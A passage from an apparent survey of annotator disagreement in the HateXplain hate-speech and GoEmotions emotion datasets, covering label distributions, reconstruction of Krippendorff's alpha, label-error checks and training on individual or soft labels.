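Davidson and colleagues separated hate speech from offensive language because earlier classifiers had often treated any slur as hate speech. Mathew and colleagues adopted their three classes for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language was any other strong language, such as a quoted rap lyric or a slur that members of a group use among themselves. They told their annotators that a single word, however offensive, did not make a tweet hateful.

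Despite the shared class names, the labels were distributed differently. Davidson and colleagues' annotators called 5% of their tweets hateful, 76% offensive and 17% neither. Among the HateXplain tweets with a majority label, 8% are hateful, 26% offensive and 66% normal. The gap has no single obvious cause, because the word lists, the years and the annotators all differed. Still, it is quite risky to merge the two datasets on the assumption that "offensive" means the same in both.

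HateXplain's annotators also chose which groups a post attacked, from 16 defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, or indigenous or migrant status, plus "none" and "other". Mathew and colleagues counted a group as a target if at least two of a post's three annotators chose it. They kept only the ten groups that were targets in at least 100 posts.

The hateful posts most often targeted Black people (labelled "African"), Muslims and Jews, while the offensive posts most often targeted women, Black people and gay people. Annotators of an earlier dataset by Davidson and colleagues also tended to regard racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as only offensive. Women may therefore appear so often as targets of the offensive posts partly because of how annotators rank different kinds of abuse.

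In the conference version of their paper, Mathew and colleagues call one target label "LGBTQ". In a corrected version, they explain that the label in the data was "homosexual" and that they had removed other categories of sexual orientation and gender because those were rare. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) still lists LGBTQ people among the dataset's targets. Results for this label are mostly about gay people and are poor evidence about, for example, abuse of transgender people.

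### The annotators

Mathew and colleagues recruited only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. These requirements favour experienced and careful workers but don't test whether they know the slang of American politics or the groups under attack.

The team therefore ran a pilot in which 621 workers each labelled 20 posts for class and target, with worked examples to guide them. They kept the 253 workers (41%) who could classify posts accurately, though the paper doesn't give a pass mark. People whose idea of hate speech differed from the team's were presumably less likely to pass, so this selection probably raised the agreement figures. Demszky and colleagues probably raised theirs too, by choosing the GoEmotions emotions partly for high agreement. Three randomly chosen members of the public would probably agree less often than HateXplain's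 annotators did.

In the main task, the team issued posts in batches of about 200 and collected three votes on each post, for a total of 60,444 votes. That is about 239 per annotator if all 253 took part, compared with about 2,600 in GoEmotions. The work was also unevenly distributed. Muhumuza and colleagues found only 106 annotators with at least 50 posts each in the training data. Many of the others cast too few votes to show whether they were strict or just happened to get unpleasant posts.

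The released data include an ID number for each annotator but no age, gender, ethnicity or country, so researchers can't check, for instance, whether Black and white annotators judged posts about Black people differently. The annotators knew little about the writers, since they saw neither profiles nor earlier posts. This matters because whether a slur is hateful or friendly under the class scheme can depend on who wrote it.

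### Class and platform

The majority labels are distributed very unevenly between the two platforms:

| Majority label | Twitter | Gab | Total | Share from Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 708 | 5,227 | 5,935 | 88% |
| Offensive | 2,328 | 3,152 | 5,480 | 58% |
| Normal | 5,770 | 2,044 | 7,814 | 26% |
| None (three different votes) | 249 | 670 | 919 | 73% |
| Total | 9,055 | 11,093 | 20,148 | 55% |

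Among posts with a majority label, half of those from Gab are hateful, compared with 8% of those from Twitter. Some difference is to be expected because, according to *What is Gab?*, the site welcomed people whom Twitter had banned, often for abuse, and hate words were 2.4 times as common there as on Twitter. But Mathew and colleagues searched both platforms with the same merged list, which should have reduced the difference. It may have remained so large because Gab users wrote the listed words with more hostility, or because they used the more hateful words on the list more often. The 45 terms chosen for Gab could have contributed, since they were meant to pick out explicit hate there.

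A classifier could exploit the imbalance without reading the posts. Labelling every Gab post hateful and every tweet normal would be right for 10,997 of the 19,229 posts with a majority label, or 57%. Labelling every post normal would be right for 41%. BERT, which Mathew and colleagues trained on the text and the majority labels, reached 69%. Knowing only the platform would therefore be enough to achieve more than half of BERT's improvement over labelling every post normal.

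BERT was not given the platform's name, but it could have inferred the platform from the text. The two sets of posts don't overlap in time, so a post about the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, must be a tweet. Each platform also has its own slang and common topics. This doesn't prove that BERT used the platform as a shortcut, since the hateful posts on Gab also contain hateful language that a good classifier should recognize. A simple check would be to score a classifier separately on tweets and Gab posts, which is easy because the post IDs include the platform's name. A classifier that had mainly learned to recognize Gab would do much worse on the 708 hateful tweets and the 2,044 normal Gab posts than its overall score suggests.

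### Posts with three different votes

The version of HateXplain on the data-sharing site Hugging Face omits the 919 posts without a majority label, as does the team's own benchmark. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* lists 15,383 posts for training, 1,922 for validation and 1,924 for testing, a total of 19,229. This version keeps the individual votes on those posts, and the team's original repository has the votes on the other 919.

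Leaving these posts out makes little difference to accuracy scores, because they are only 4.6% of the dataset. If BERT had to label them as well, and the right answer for each were picked at random from its three votes, BERT would be right on a third of them. Its overall accuracy would fall from 0.69 to about 0.67.

The omission matters more to researchers who study disagreement. In the benchmark, at least two annotators always agree, so the largest share in a soft label is either 1 or 0.67. A model trained on these soft labels gets no examples of posts whose votes are split evenly among the three classes, and the test set can't be used to check whether it recognizes them. Gab posts were also about twice as likely as tweets to receive three different votes (6.0% against 2.7%), so the omission removes a larger share of posts from Gab, which supplies most of the benchmark's hate speech.

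### Rebuilding the alpha of 0.46

Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 but don't say whether they included the 919 posts when calculating it. The published counts are enough to work this out.

The calculation starts with how often annotators split two to one. Muhumuza and colleagues found such splits on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 test posts. They give the size of the test set as 1,892, but their counts by class add up to 1,924, the same as in the released data, so the test rate is 49.4%. The rate across both sets is 48.8%. Muhumuza and colleagues don't give a figure for the validation posts, but it is reasonable to assume the same rate there because Mathew and colleagues split the data so that each part had the same mix of classes.

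Alpha compares pairs of votes, and each post has three:

| Votes on the post | Posts (estimated, except the last kind) | Agreeing pairs per post | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 9,849 | 3 | 29,547 |
| Two to one | 9,380 | 1 | 9,380 |
| All different | 919 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20,148 | | 38,927 |

There are 60,444 pairs in all, so the observed agreement is 38,927 / 60,444, or 64.4%.

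Chance agreement depends on how many votes each class received, which is not the same as how many majority labels it received. In the test set, 504 posts had three votes for normal, 278 had two, and 267 had one. That makes 2,335 of 5,772 votes, or about 40%. The other 60% went to hateful and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues' counts don't fix the exact division, but if it was even, the probability that two randomly drawn votes match is

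0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.34

The most uneven division that their counts allow would raise this only to 0.35, so the assumption hardly affects the result. A further assumption is that the other posts had similar vote shares to the test set. Alpha is then

α = 1 − (1 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.46

With a chance agreement of 0.35, it would be 0.45. The correction for drawing votes without replacement makes no visible difference with 60,000 votes.

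Excluding the 919 posts leaves the number of agreeing pairs at 38,927 but reduces the total to 57,687. Observed agreement rises to 67.5%, and alpha to 0.50 or 0.51. The published 0.46 must therefore include the posts that the team later dropped. The team deserves credit for reporting the lower figure, but it slightly understates agreement on the posts that most researchers use.

The reconstruction also confirms that 0.46 measures agreement on the three classes. *Learning to Explain* (2026) mistakenly presents it as agreement on rationales, the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Agreement on rationales has a different value.

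*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower alpha for the class labels, 0.42. The difference is too large to be due to rounding. An alpha of 0.42 would require pairs of annotators to agree on about 62% of posts. On the benchmark posts alone, that would mean two-to-one splits on 57% instead of 49%.

None of the obvious explanations accounts for the lower alpha that Muscato and colleagues report. Leaving out the 919 posts raises alpha, and merging hateful and offensive into one class would too. Weighting the classes as steps from normal to offensive to hateful would probably also raise it, because many of the splits are between neighbouring steps. Using only posts with a hateful or offensive majority, for which the team collected rationales, would give about 0.30. Muscato and colleagues may have selected posts in some other way or made an error, but they don't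 describe their calculation in enough detail to tell. The 0.46 is safer to cite because it can be reproduced from the counts.

### Is 0.46 high for hate speech?

Mathew and colleagues call their alpha "much higher than other hate speech datasets" and cite two earlier ones, a set of Facebook comments from 2017 and the tweets of Ousidhoum and colleagues. The second comparison is between different kinds of task. Ousidhoum and colleagues report alphas of 0.15 for English, 0.20 for Arabic and 0.24 for French, each averaged over five different questions about each tweet. One question had six possible answers, such as abusive, hateful, disrespectful and fearful, and annotators could choose more than one. Another asked how the tweet made the annotators themselves feel, and there is little reason to expect five people to feel the same. Such an average is almost bound to be lower than the alpha for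 a single choice among three classes.

Other studies offer closer comparisons. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 56 people judged whether tweets about the European refugee crisis were hate speech, whether they should be banned and how offensive they were. In *#MeTooMA* (2019), annotators labelled tweets about the MeToo movement for hate speech, among other things. *Multi3Hate* (2024) has separate figures for annotators from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, who judged whether items were hate speech.

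Perhaps the best comparison is with Davidson and colleagues, because HateXplain took its classes from them. The only agreement score they report is 92%, which came from CrowdFlower, the crowdsourcing company they used, and isn't corrected for chance. They also report that annotators were unanimous on 66% of tweets and that at least two-thirds of them agreed on about 98%. If every tweet had exactly three votes (some had more), pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time. Chance agreement was high, between 52% and 58%, because most votes were for "offensive". Alpha would then be between 0.45 and 0.52.

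| Dataset | What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | Five questions, averaged | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* | Three questions, reported separately | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| *Multi3Hate* | Hate speech or not, within each country | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hateful, offensive or neither | 0.45 to 0.52 (estimated) |
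| Mathew and colleagues (HateXplain) | Hateful, offensive or normal | 0.46 |
| *#MeTooMA* | Hate speech | 0.78 |

HateXplain's annotators therefore agreed much more than those of some earlier datasets, about as much as those of the dataset whose classes it borrowed, and far less than those of *#MeTooMA*. The figures also depend on which posts and classes the researchers chose, so they don't show whose annotators were most careful. A dataset of obvious threats and friendly greetings would have an alpha near 1, but it would be of little use for studying the posts that people find hard to judge.

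*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* notes that Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. HateXplain's alpha is well below both thresholds. The thresholds come from content analysis, where researchers train coders to be interchangeable. HateXplain's annotators were not, since two who labelled the same post chose different classes about 36% of the time. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants one reliable label per post, but it gives researchers who study disagreement more than 10,000 posts to work with.

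## Errors, missing context and annotators' habits in GoEmotions

Some labels in GoEmotions are clearly wrong. For example, a comment that calls two children repulsive is labeled "approval". It is harder to tell how much of the annotators' disagreement comes from mistakes like this and how much comes from people reading the same comment differently.

### Surge AI's check

In July 2022 Surge AI, a company that sells data annotation, announced that 30% of GoEmotions was "severely mislabeled". The company had its own annotators judge whether the existing labels on 1,000 randomly chosen comments were acceptable, and counted "strong errors" in 308 of them. Its examples include "daaaaaamn girl!" labelled as anger, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love, and the joke "Hi dying, I'm dad!" as neutral.

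The company blamed the errors on missing context and the annotators' background. Annotators saw neither the subreddit nor the comment being answered. They also all came from India, and the company thought this made them miss American slang, politics and Reddit jokes. For example, one comment says that a man's "traps" hide the sun. Under a photograph on a bodybuilding forum, this plainly refers to his shoulder muscles, but the dataset labels the comment neutral and anger.

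With 1,000 comments, chance alone would move the 31% by only about three points either way. The design is a bigger problem. The checkers could see the label they were judging, which may have made them more willing to accept it, while working for a company that stood to gain from finding errors may have made them less willing. Surge AI doesn't report how many people checked each comment, how often they agreed, what made an error "strong", or whether they saw the context that the original annotators lacked. It also gives no baseline, which matters because people will reject some of anyone's labels on a task where the mean kappa is 0.29. Surge AI had relabelled the dataset itself, so it could have mixed its own labels with Google's and counted how often checkers rejected each. Without that comparison, we can't separate the mistakes in the 31% from ordinary differences of opinion.

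Some of the supposed errors also follow the instructions. Annotators were told to choose Neutral when unsure, so someone who didn't know who "orange man" was followed the instructions by choosing it for a comment mocking his critics. The label is uninformative, but the annotator didn't misread the comment. The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google's harmful approach to AI development* (2022) similarly concluded from Surge AI's post that the annotators had been given an impossible task and had not necessarily done it badly.

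The examples also don't show which of the two causes matters more. Readers can recognize the sarcasm about cold McDonald's without the thread and with little knowledge of America, and Surge AI admits that it can't explain the label on the comment about repulsive children. Separating the causes would require Indian and American annotators to label the same comments, with and without the thread.

Even if 31% is right, mistakes of this kind may explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose each comment had one correct label and annotators missed it only by mistake, independently of each other. If each vote were wrong 31% of the time, all three annotators would be right on 33% of comments (0.69³). They were unanimous on only 13.6%, which would require an error rate of about 49%. Single votes may well contain more errors than the labels Surge AI checked, especially if it used the smaller version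 of the data, in which two people had to choose each label. But Surge AI attributes the errors mainly to unfamiliar slang, which would often lead annotators to agree on the same wrong label, as when all three take a friendly swear word for anger.

### Warmerdam's search with simple models

Vincent Warmerdam, then at the software company Rasa, had found suspicious labels a year earlier with much less effort. For his 2021 blog post *Bad Labels*, he trained simple classifiers to predict one emotion at a time and sorted the comments by how confidently the classifier contradicted the label. Simple classifiers can't memorize odd examples, so labels that break the general pattern stand out. He then read the top 20 results for each emotion. They included "Thanks. Nice input as always." marked as not gratitude, a comment beginning "love love love this" marked as not love, and "Weird game lol" marked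 as love.

Warmerdam gave no overall error rate, and his method couldn't have produced one because it puts the most suspicious labels first. It does show that obvious errors exist and are easy to find. He acknowledged that context and culture affect how people interpret emotion.

Some of them may be errors in single votes. The course based on the post, Calmcode's *Searching for Label Errors in GoEmotions*, uses the full release, which has a row for each vote. If the post did too, a row marked "not gratitude" could come from one annotator when the other two chose gratitude, or from someone who chose admiration and didn't bother to add a second label.

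Searches like Warmerdam's are also poor at finding the misunderstandings that most bothered Surge AI, though they are better at catching slips. A simple classifier relies heavily on individual words, so it would probably accept the label love for "I love when they send in the wrong meat". It might even flag the label of an annotator who had noticed the sarcasm.

### The evidence on Indian annotators

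Demszky and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses in a disclaimer at the end of their paper. They say that the dataset is "not representative of global diversity" and warn that its biases, including those of the annotator pool, probably affect the labels and the precision and recall of any classifier trained on them.

GoEmotions defended its annotator pool by citing a study of speech, which found that Indians and Americans share most dimensions of emotion. But two groups can share these dimensions and still disagree about a particular remark. Both might distinguish anger from amusement, for example, but differ over whether "how dare you" is a joke.

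Other research on speech found a difference between cultures. *Speak or shout?*, an article on emotion in the voice, describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which English-speaking Canadians and Indians listened to nonsense sentences that sounded like English or Hindi. Each group recognized anger, fear, happiness and sadness more accurately in its own language, and the Indian listeners did better on English if they were more proficient in it. This isn't a close match for GoEmotions either, because Google's annotators were native English speakers, unlike the Indian listeners, and nonsense sentences contain no idioms. Surge AI's examples are more direct evidence of misread slang, though the company picked them to make its case.

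### What happens when context is added

Short comments often leave out the context a reader needs to identify the emotion. Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023), in *Context Unlocks Emotions*, discuss the comment "Noooo not the booze", which GoEmotions labels Neutral. If someone has just spilled the drinks, the writer is probably sad or disappointed. If a friend has offered a choice of alcohol or soda, the writer may only be declining the alcohol. For "Wow!!!", labelled excitement and surprise, the paper lists nine other emotions that would fit, from joy to anger.

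They used the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add context, rather than looking up the real threads. Each model first checked whether each comment conveyed its labelled emotion well. From the comments that failed, they took a sample of 1,000 for each model. Writing as the comment's author, the model then added one or two sentences to convey only the labelled emotion, without naming any emotion.

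Workers on Mechanical Turk tested the result for GPT-4 by rating, on a five-point scale, how far a text expressed its label. Each worker saw only the original or only the extended version of a comment. Across the nine labels tested, the average rating rose from 2.87 to 3.49. The increase was statistically significant for every label except amusement and disapproval.

The ratings were almost bound to rise, because the labels stayed the same and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to suit them. One comment, which says that a woman is crazy, "the straightjacket type", is labelled admiration. GPT-4 added praise for her "unwavering dedication and passion". The extended comment fits its label, but the label was probably a mistake, which the added text hides.

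GPT-4 had picked the comments because they conveyed their labels poorly, yet the average rating of the unaltered comments was close to the middle of the scale. If most of the labels had been clearly wrong, the average should have been nearer to 1. Sentences written to express the emotion brought it only to 3.49. Many of the labels therefore seem weakly supported by the text rather than absurd. However, the average would have been much the same if workers had chosen the middle option whenever they were unsure.

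BERT classifiers trained on the extended comments usually did better on emotion datasets from other sources, but mostly did worse on one dataset of positive, negative and neutral tweets. The added sentences were also repetitive. Those for admiration often used "truly" and "awe", and Shvets warns that a classifier could learn these stock phrases instead of the emotion. He also says the study shows that more labels fit a comment when context is missing. That is plausible, but the evidence is a few examples and the researchers' own opinion of which emotions would fit.

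Real context would probably remove some disagreement but not all of it. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports a small re-annotation of datasets in which every remark belongs to a dialogue. Each remark had five votes, including the original label. The study attributes the disagreement to remarks that support several plausible emotions, and questions whether it is valid to assume a single correct label.

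### Using language models to find unreasonable labels

Most automatic checks treat a label as suspect if it differs from what a model would have predicted, so they can't distinguish an unusual reading from a wrong one. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a more generous standard, under which a label is reasonable if someone who would have chosen another label can still accept some reasoning that leads to it. "Relief" and "gratitude" could both be reasonable for the same comment.

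Their method gives a language model several labeled comments as examples, then asks it to label a comment that is already among them. The model could simply copy the label. If it outputs a different one, the original is presumably very implausible under the model, and the new label can serve as a correction.

To check that models weren't copying labels blindly, Chochlakis and colleagues also gave them random labels, which a good checker should usually refuse to copy. Even with the GoEmotions emotions grouped into seven clusters, only a few combinations of model and number of examples clearly distinguished random labels from real ones. GPT-4o accepted random labels too often, so the method lets some wrong labels through.

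Models accepted different annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even when two annotators' labels had little in common, so they did not simply enforce one point of view. They rejected the combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels.

A comment discussed by Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, shows how combining votes can produce a worse label than any one annotator did. The comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and its five annotators chose:

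- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

The two-vote rule leaves only approval, which three of the five annotators hadn't chosen. A checker who thought the writer was mainly relieved might call this label an error, though no annotator made an obvious mistake. Some of the errors Surge AI counted could have arisen this way. Kucharski also compared each annotator's votes with the combined labels and found that the original BERT classifier matched those labels better than 87% of the annotators did.

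Chochlakis and colleagues asked six colleagues to judge whether GoEmotions labels were reasonable, mixing labels that GPT-4o had copied with labels it had replaced:

| GPT-4o's response to the label | Judged reasonable | Judged unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it | 28 | 9 |
| Replaced it | 6 | 17 |

The judges largely agreed with GPT-4o. When they compared its replacements with the original labels, they preferred the replacement 25 times out of 26.

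The table also allows a rough check on Surge AI's figure of 31%. The judges found 24% of the labels unreasonable where GPT-4o had accepted them, and 74% where it hadn't. If GPT-4o replaced a tenth of all labels, the judges would find about 29% of the labels unreasonable, and if it replaced a fifth, about 34%. These estimates are close to Surge AI's, and they come from researchers who, unlike Surge AI, don't sell annotation services. But they rest on only 60 judgments, so the 24% could easily be anywhere from 13% to 40%. The judges were all male student researchers in their twenties. They also judged combined labels, so this estimate, too, may include errors introduced by the two-vote rule.

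Correcting the labels did not produce a better classifier. Chochlakis and colleagues measured micro-F1, which pools all the labels before calculating F1. A classifier trained on the original labels scored 0.652. Removing the rejected examples from the training data left the score at 0.652, and replacing their labels lowered it to 0.642. The score rose to 0.653 only when the language model's corrections also replaced labels in the test set. Wrong labels may do little harm to training, or the test set may contain the same mistakes, so that a classifier that learned to avoid them would not score higher.

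A language model can also wrongly flag an uncommon view as an error. On a dataset of slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed, the models did worse when the labels were based on the writer being a member of the group than when they were based on the writer being an outsider. Chochlakis and colleagues urge caution in sensitive settings and suggest showing a rejected label to the annotator again before changing it.

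### How many labels annotators give

An annotator's habits can be seen only across many labels. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for such habits in all 211,225 rows of the raw GoEmotions release in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*.

They first measured how many labels each annotator tends to give. A simple average would be unfair, since some annotators may have received more emotional comments than others. Öhman and colleagues therefore compared each annotator only with the others who had labelled the same comment:

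breadth of annotator r = average over r's comments of (number of labels r gave − mean number the others gave)

If an annotator chooses joy and excitement for a comment and two others choose one label each, the difference is 2 − 1, or +1. On the next comment, the annotator chooses one label and the others choose one and two, so the difference is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The annotator's breadth is the average of the two differences, +0.25.

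GoEmotions annotators each labelled between three and 4,800 comments, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), so Öhman and colleagues kept only the 76 with at least 100 comparisons. These annotators' breadth ranged from −0.24 to +1.94, with a median of −0.06, and half of them fell between −0.12 and +0.10. The second-highest breadth was +0.71.

Most annotators therefore differ little in breadth, as expected when 83% of votes have one label. The differences are still too large to be due to chance, which would move an annotator's breadth by only about 0.01 over 2,600 comments, a typical number. The few broad annotators can also affect the smaller version of the data disproportionately. Someone who ticks three emotions is more likely to match a colleague on one of them than someone who ticks one, and the two-vote rule keeps only labels that at least two annotators chose.

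It isn't clear whether annotators who choose many labels are making a mistake. The instructions asked them to choose every emotion they were reasonably confident of, and people may differ in how confident they need to be. But an annotator who averages nearly two more labels per comment than everyone else may have misunderstood the task.

### Which emotions annotators merge

Two annotators who give equally many labels may still combine different ones. Öhman and colleagues examined six pairs of neighbouring emotions:

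- anger and annoyance
- fear and nervousness
- joy and excitement
- sadness and grief
- gratitude and admiration
- surprise and realization

For each pair of emotions, Öhman and colleagues calculated how often an annotator merged the two by choosing both for the same comment, compared with the others who labelled the same comments. Broad annotators merge emotions more often simply because they give more labels, so the researchers estimated how much merging each annotator's breadth would predict and subtracted it. A positive value means that the annotator merges the pair more than expected, and a negative value means less than expected.

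Between 46 and 67 annotators had enough data for each pair. The same person could merge one pair and separate another, so a general tendency to add labels doesn't explain all of their choices. For example, an annotator may tick both anger and annoyance because they think an angry person is always annoyed, but treat joy and excitement as alternatives.

This result is less certain than the one on breadth. Few votes contain both emotions of a pair, particularly for a rare emotion such as grief, and leftover differences of this kind would appear by chance even if all annotators had the same habits. A simple test would be to split each annotator's comments in half and check whether those who merge anger and annoyance in one half also do so in the other, but Öhman and colleagues don't report one.

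The measure also covers only votes that contain both emotions. If one annotator always chooses annoyance where another chooses anger, neither merges the pair, and the measure misses their disagreement. It therefore doesn't show how often annotators set different thresholds between mild anger and anger, a choice the thin GoEmotions definitions left to them.

### "Very unclear" and missing votes

Annotators marked 3,411 rows as very unclear. Among annotators with at least 100 votes, some never used this option, while one used it for about 12.6% of their comments. These rows have no emotion marked, but that doesn't mean the annotator thought the comment was unemotional. Anyone who averages the raw file's columns without first removing these rows will count them as votes against all 27 emotions.

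Öhman and colleagues show with an invented example how much a soft label can conceal. Three annotators judge a passage for fear and anticipation, in three different ways:

| Case | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Share for fear | Share for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | fear | fear | anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
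| C | fear and anticipation | fear | left blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In case A, one annotator finds both emotions in the passage and another finds none. In case B, all three find an emotion but disagree about which. In case C, only two annotators answered, and the shares match those in the other cases only if the missing answer counts as a vote against both emotions. Leaving it out changes the shares to 1 for fear and 1/2 for anticipation.

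The majority label is fear in all three cases. The soft label preserves more information, but it is also the same in all three, so a classifier trained on it could not learn that everyone in case B found the passage emotional and that one person in case A did not. The raw GoEmotions rows distinguish the cases because they record which labels each annotator chose together and who found the comment unclear.

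### A novel and a scale of intensity

Öhman and colleagues compared GoEmotions with two other datasets. One consists of 1,677 passages, each about a sentence long, from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants labelled each passage with up to three of eight emotions. The assistants were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group, and had read the whole novel before they started.

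Disagreement remained high even though these conditions avoid both of the problems that Surge AI blamed. The two annotators who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of the passages and shared at least one emotion on 62%. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.09 and 0.28, depending on the emotion. Context and a common background therefore don't guarantee agreement, although literary prose may be harder to label than Reddit comments.

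Much of this disagreement followed a pattern. When the first annotator chose anger, the second chose disgust 2.4 times as often as she did overall. The first annotator often combined anger and disgust, so both emotions may well be present in these passages. By contrast, when the first annotator chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as she did overall, but each of them combined fear and anticipation less often than chance would predict, so they seem to have treated the two as alternative interpretations of the same danger.

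The third annotator gave an emotion for only 184 passages. Her agreement with the first, measured by macro-F1, was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 on those 184 passages, so most of the apparent disagreement came from the passages she left blank. She had apparently labelled the easier passages, since the other two annotators also agreed more on them (0.49 against 0.38), so the 0.39 can't be applied to the whole book.

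The other dataset is the English part of BRIGHTER, a collection in 28 languages. Five to 30 people rated each of its 5,655 texts from 0 to 3 on six emotions. These ratings let Öhman and colleagues separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about its strength among those who see it. Annotators disagreed roughly twice as much about whether fear was present as about whether anger was, on a measure that is lowest when everyone agrees and highest when they split evenly. Disagreement about strength varied much less across emotions.

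GoEmotions has no scale for how strong an emotion is, so an annotator who sees a trace of fear must either choose the fear label or leave it out. Two annotators who both notice the trace can then appear to disagree completely.

Öhman and colleagues present all these findings as patterns in the votes, not as causes. An annotator might habitually merge two emotions because of how they understand them, as a strategy for getting through the work, or because choosing one emotion brings a related one to mind.

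### Telling an error from a difference in reading

The annotator ID numbers help separate slips from habits, because they link each annotator's labels. Someone who chooses approval for an insult once in 2,000 comments probably slipped, while someone who chooses anger for nearly every comment with a swear word has a habit. A habit can also be a mistake, so other evidence is needed to judge whether it is defensible.

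Asking annotators to label some comments again, weeks later and in a different order, would help to identify slips, because they are unlikely to make the same slip twice but should repeat an interpretation they are sure of. A different second label could also mean that the annotator was unsure both times, so it shouldn't automatically replace the first.

Researchers could directly apply the standard of Chochlakis and colleagues to a settled reading by asking annotators for their reasons, then asking people who had chosen differently whether those reasons make sense. For the comment about September, a good reason to choose relief is that the writer is glad the wait is over. An annotator who chose love for the comment about the wrong meat because it contains the word "love" would have a bad reason. This would require new annotation, because GoEmotions doesn't include annotators' reasons.

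Missing context can be tested separately, because the raw release identifies each comment's subreddit and the comment it replies to. Researchers could show annotators the real thread, where it still exists, and see whether their votes change. If people who were split between anger and amusement all choose amusement, they lacked information. If they remain split, they probably read the comment differently. Researchers could also ask the commenters what they felt, but that would not settle every case, since a commenter may fail to put a feeling into words.

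A fairer version of Surge AI's check would mix the original votes with new votes from other annotators and with random labels. Several checkers would judge each label without knowing its source. If they rejected 31% of the original votes but also 20% of the new ones, only the 11-point difference would be evidence against the original annotators. A good place to start would be the 3,746 comments on which no two annotators shared a label. The sample should also include unanimous comments, since a misunderstanding shared by all the annotators would not show up as disagreement.

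## Training and scoring models on individual votes

Researchers can train a model on all the votes without first deciding which of them are mistakes. They can use the vote shares as the target, train a separate part of the model for each annotator, or include the annotator's identity in the model's input and have it predict that person's vote. If annotators A and B called a post hateful and annotator C called it offensive, a standard classifier, by contrast, would learn only that the post is hateful.

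### Soft labels

A classifier for HateXplain's three classes reads a post and outputs a probability for each class. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far this output is from the target. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the target for class k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. If the target is the majority label, pₖ is 1 for hateful and 0 for the other classes, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the post is hateful. If the target is the soft label, the loss for the example post is

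L = −0.67 log q(hateful) − 0.33 log q(offensive)

The loss is lowest, at 0.64 with natural logarithms, when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. A model that assigned a probability of 0.98 to hateful and 0.01 to each of the other two classes would have a loss of 1.55, although its loss against the majority label would be almost zero.

Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), instead. It equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they are split. Training can't change the votes, so the two losses have the same effect on the model.

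Another option is to list the post three times in the training data, twice as hateful and once as offensive. The average of the three losses equals the soft-label loss, but each training step moves the model towards one person's answer instead of the mix of votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared the two approaches on small photographs with about 50 votes each. They drew between five and 50 votes per image and trained models either on soft labels or on one vote per image in each pass through the data. The models trained on single votes were better at predicting the full vote shares of new images, with a loss of 0.565 against 0.586 when five votes were drawn. They suggest that soft labels work less well when they are based on too few votes to be accurate. But the gap was almost as large with 50 votes as with ten, and they ran each comparison only five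 times.

Label smoothing is a technique that needs no extra votes. It takes the same amount of probability from every item's majority label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested it on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one followed from the other. With soft labels, the model's uncertainty about a pair had a correlation of 0.64 with how much people disagreed about it. With smoothing, the correlation never exceeded 0.49 at any of the five strengths tested. Smoothing treats every item as slightly ambiguous, so the model can't learn which ones really are. Accuracy against the majority label hardly differed (0.78 with soft labels and 0.77 with majority labels), so accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit of soft labels.

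### Who gets outvoted

A soft label doesn't record who cast the dissenting vote, which matters if some annotators are outvoted much more often than others. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, therefore calculated Cohen's kappa between each GoEmotions annotator's votes and the majority labels on the same comments. Most annotators agreed with the majority to a similar degree on joy, but 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3 on disgust.

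Kappa doesn't show whether these 27 people share a different idea of disgust or labelled carelessly. Low values are also unsurprising for disgust, since two randomly chosen votes on it have a kappa of 0.24.

GoEmotions has no information on its annotators' backgrounds, so Prabhakaran and colleagues used a sentiment dataset that does. Agreement with the majority vote averaged a kappa of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is less certain than the test suggests, because some annotators seem to have been counted more than once. The reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators.

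### One head per annotator

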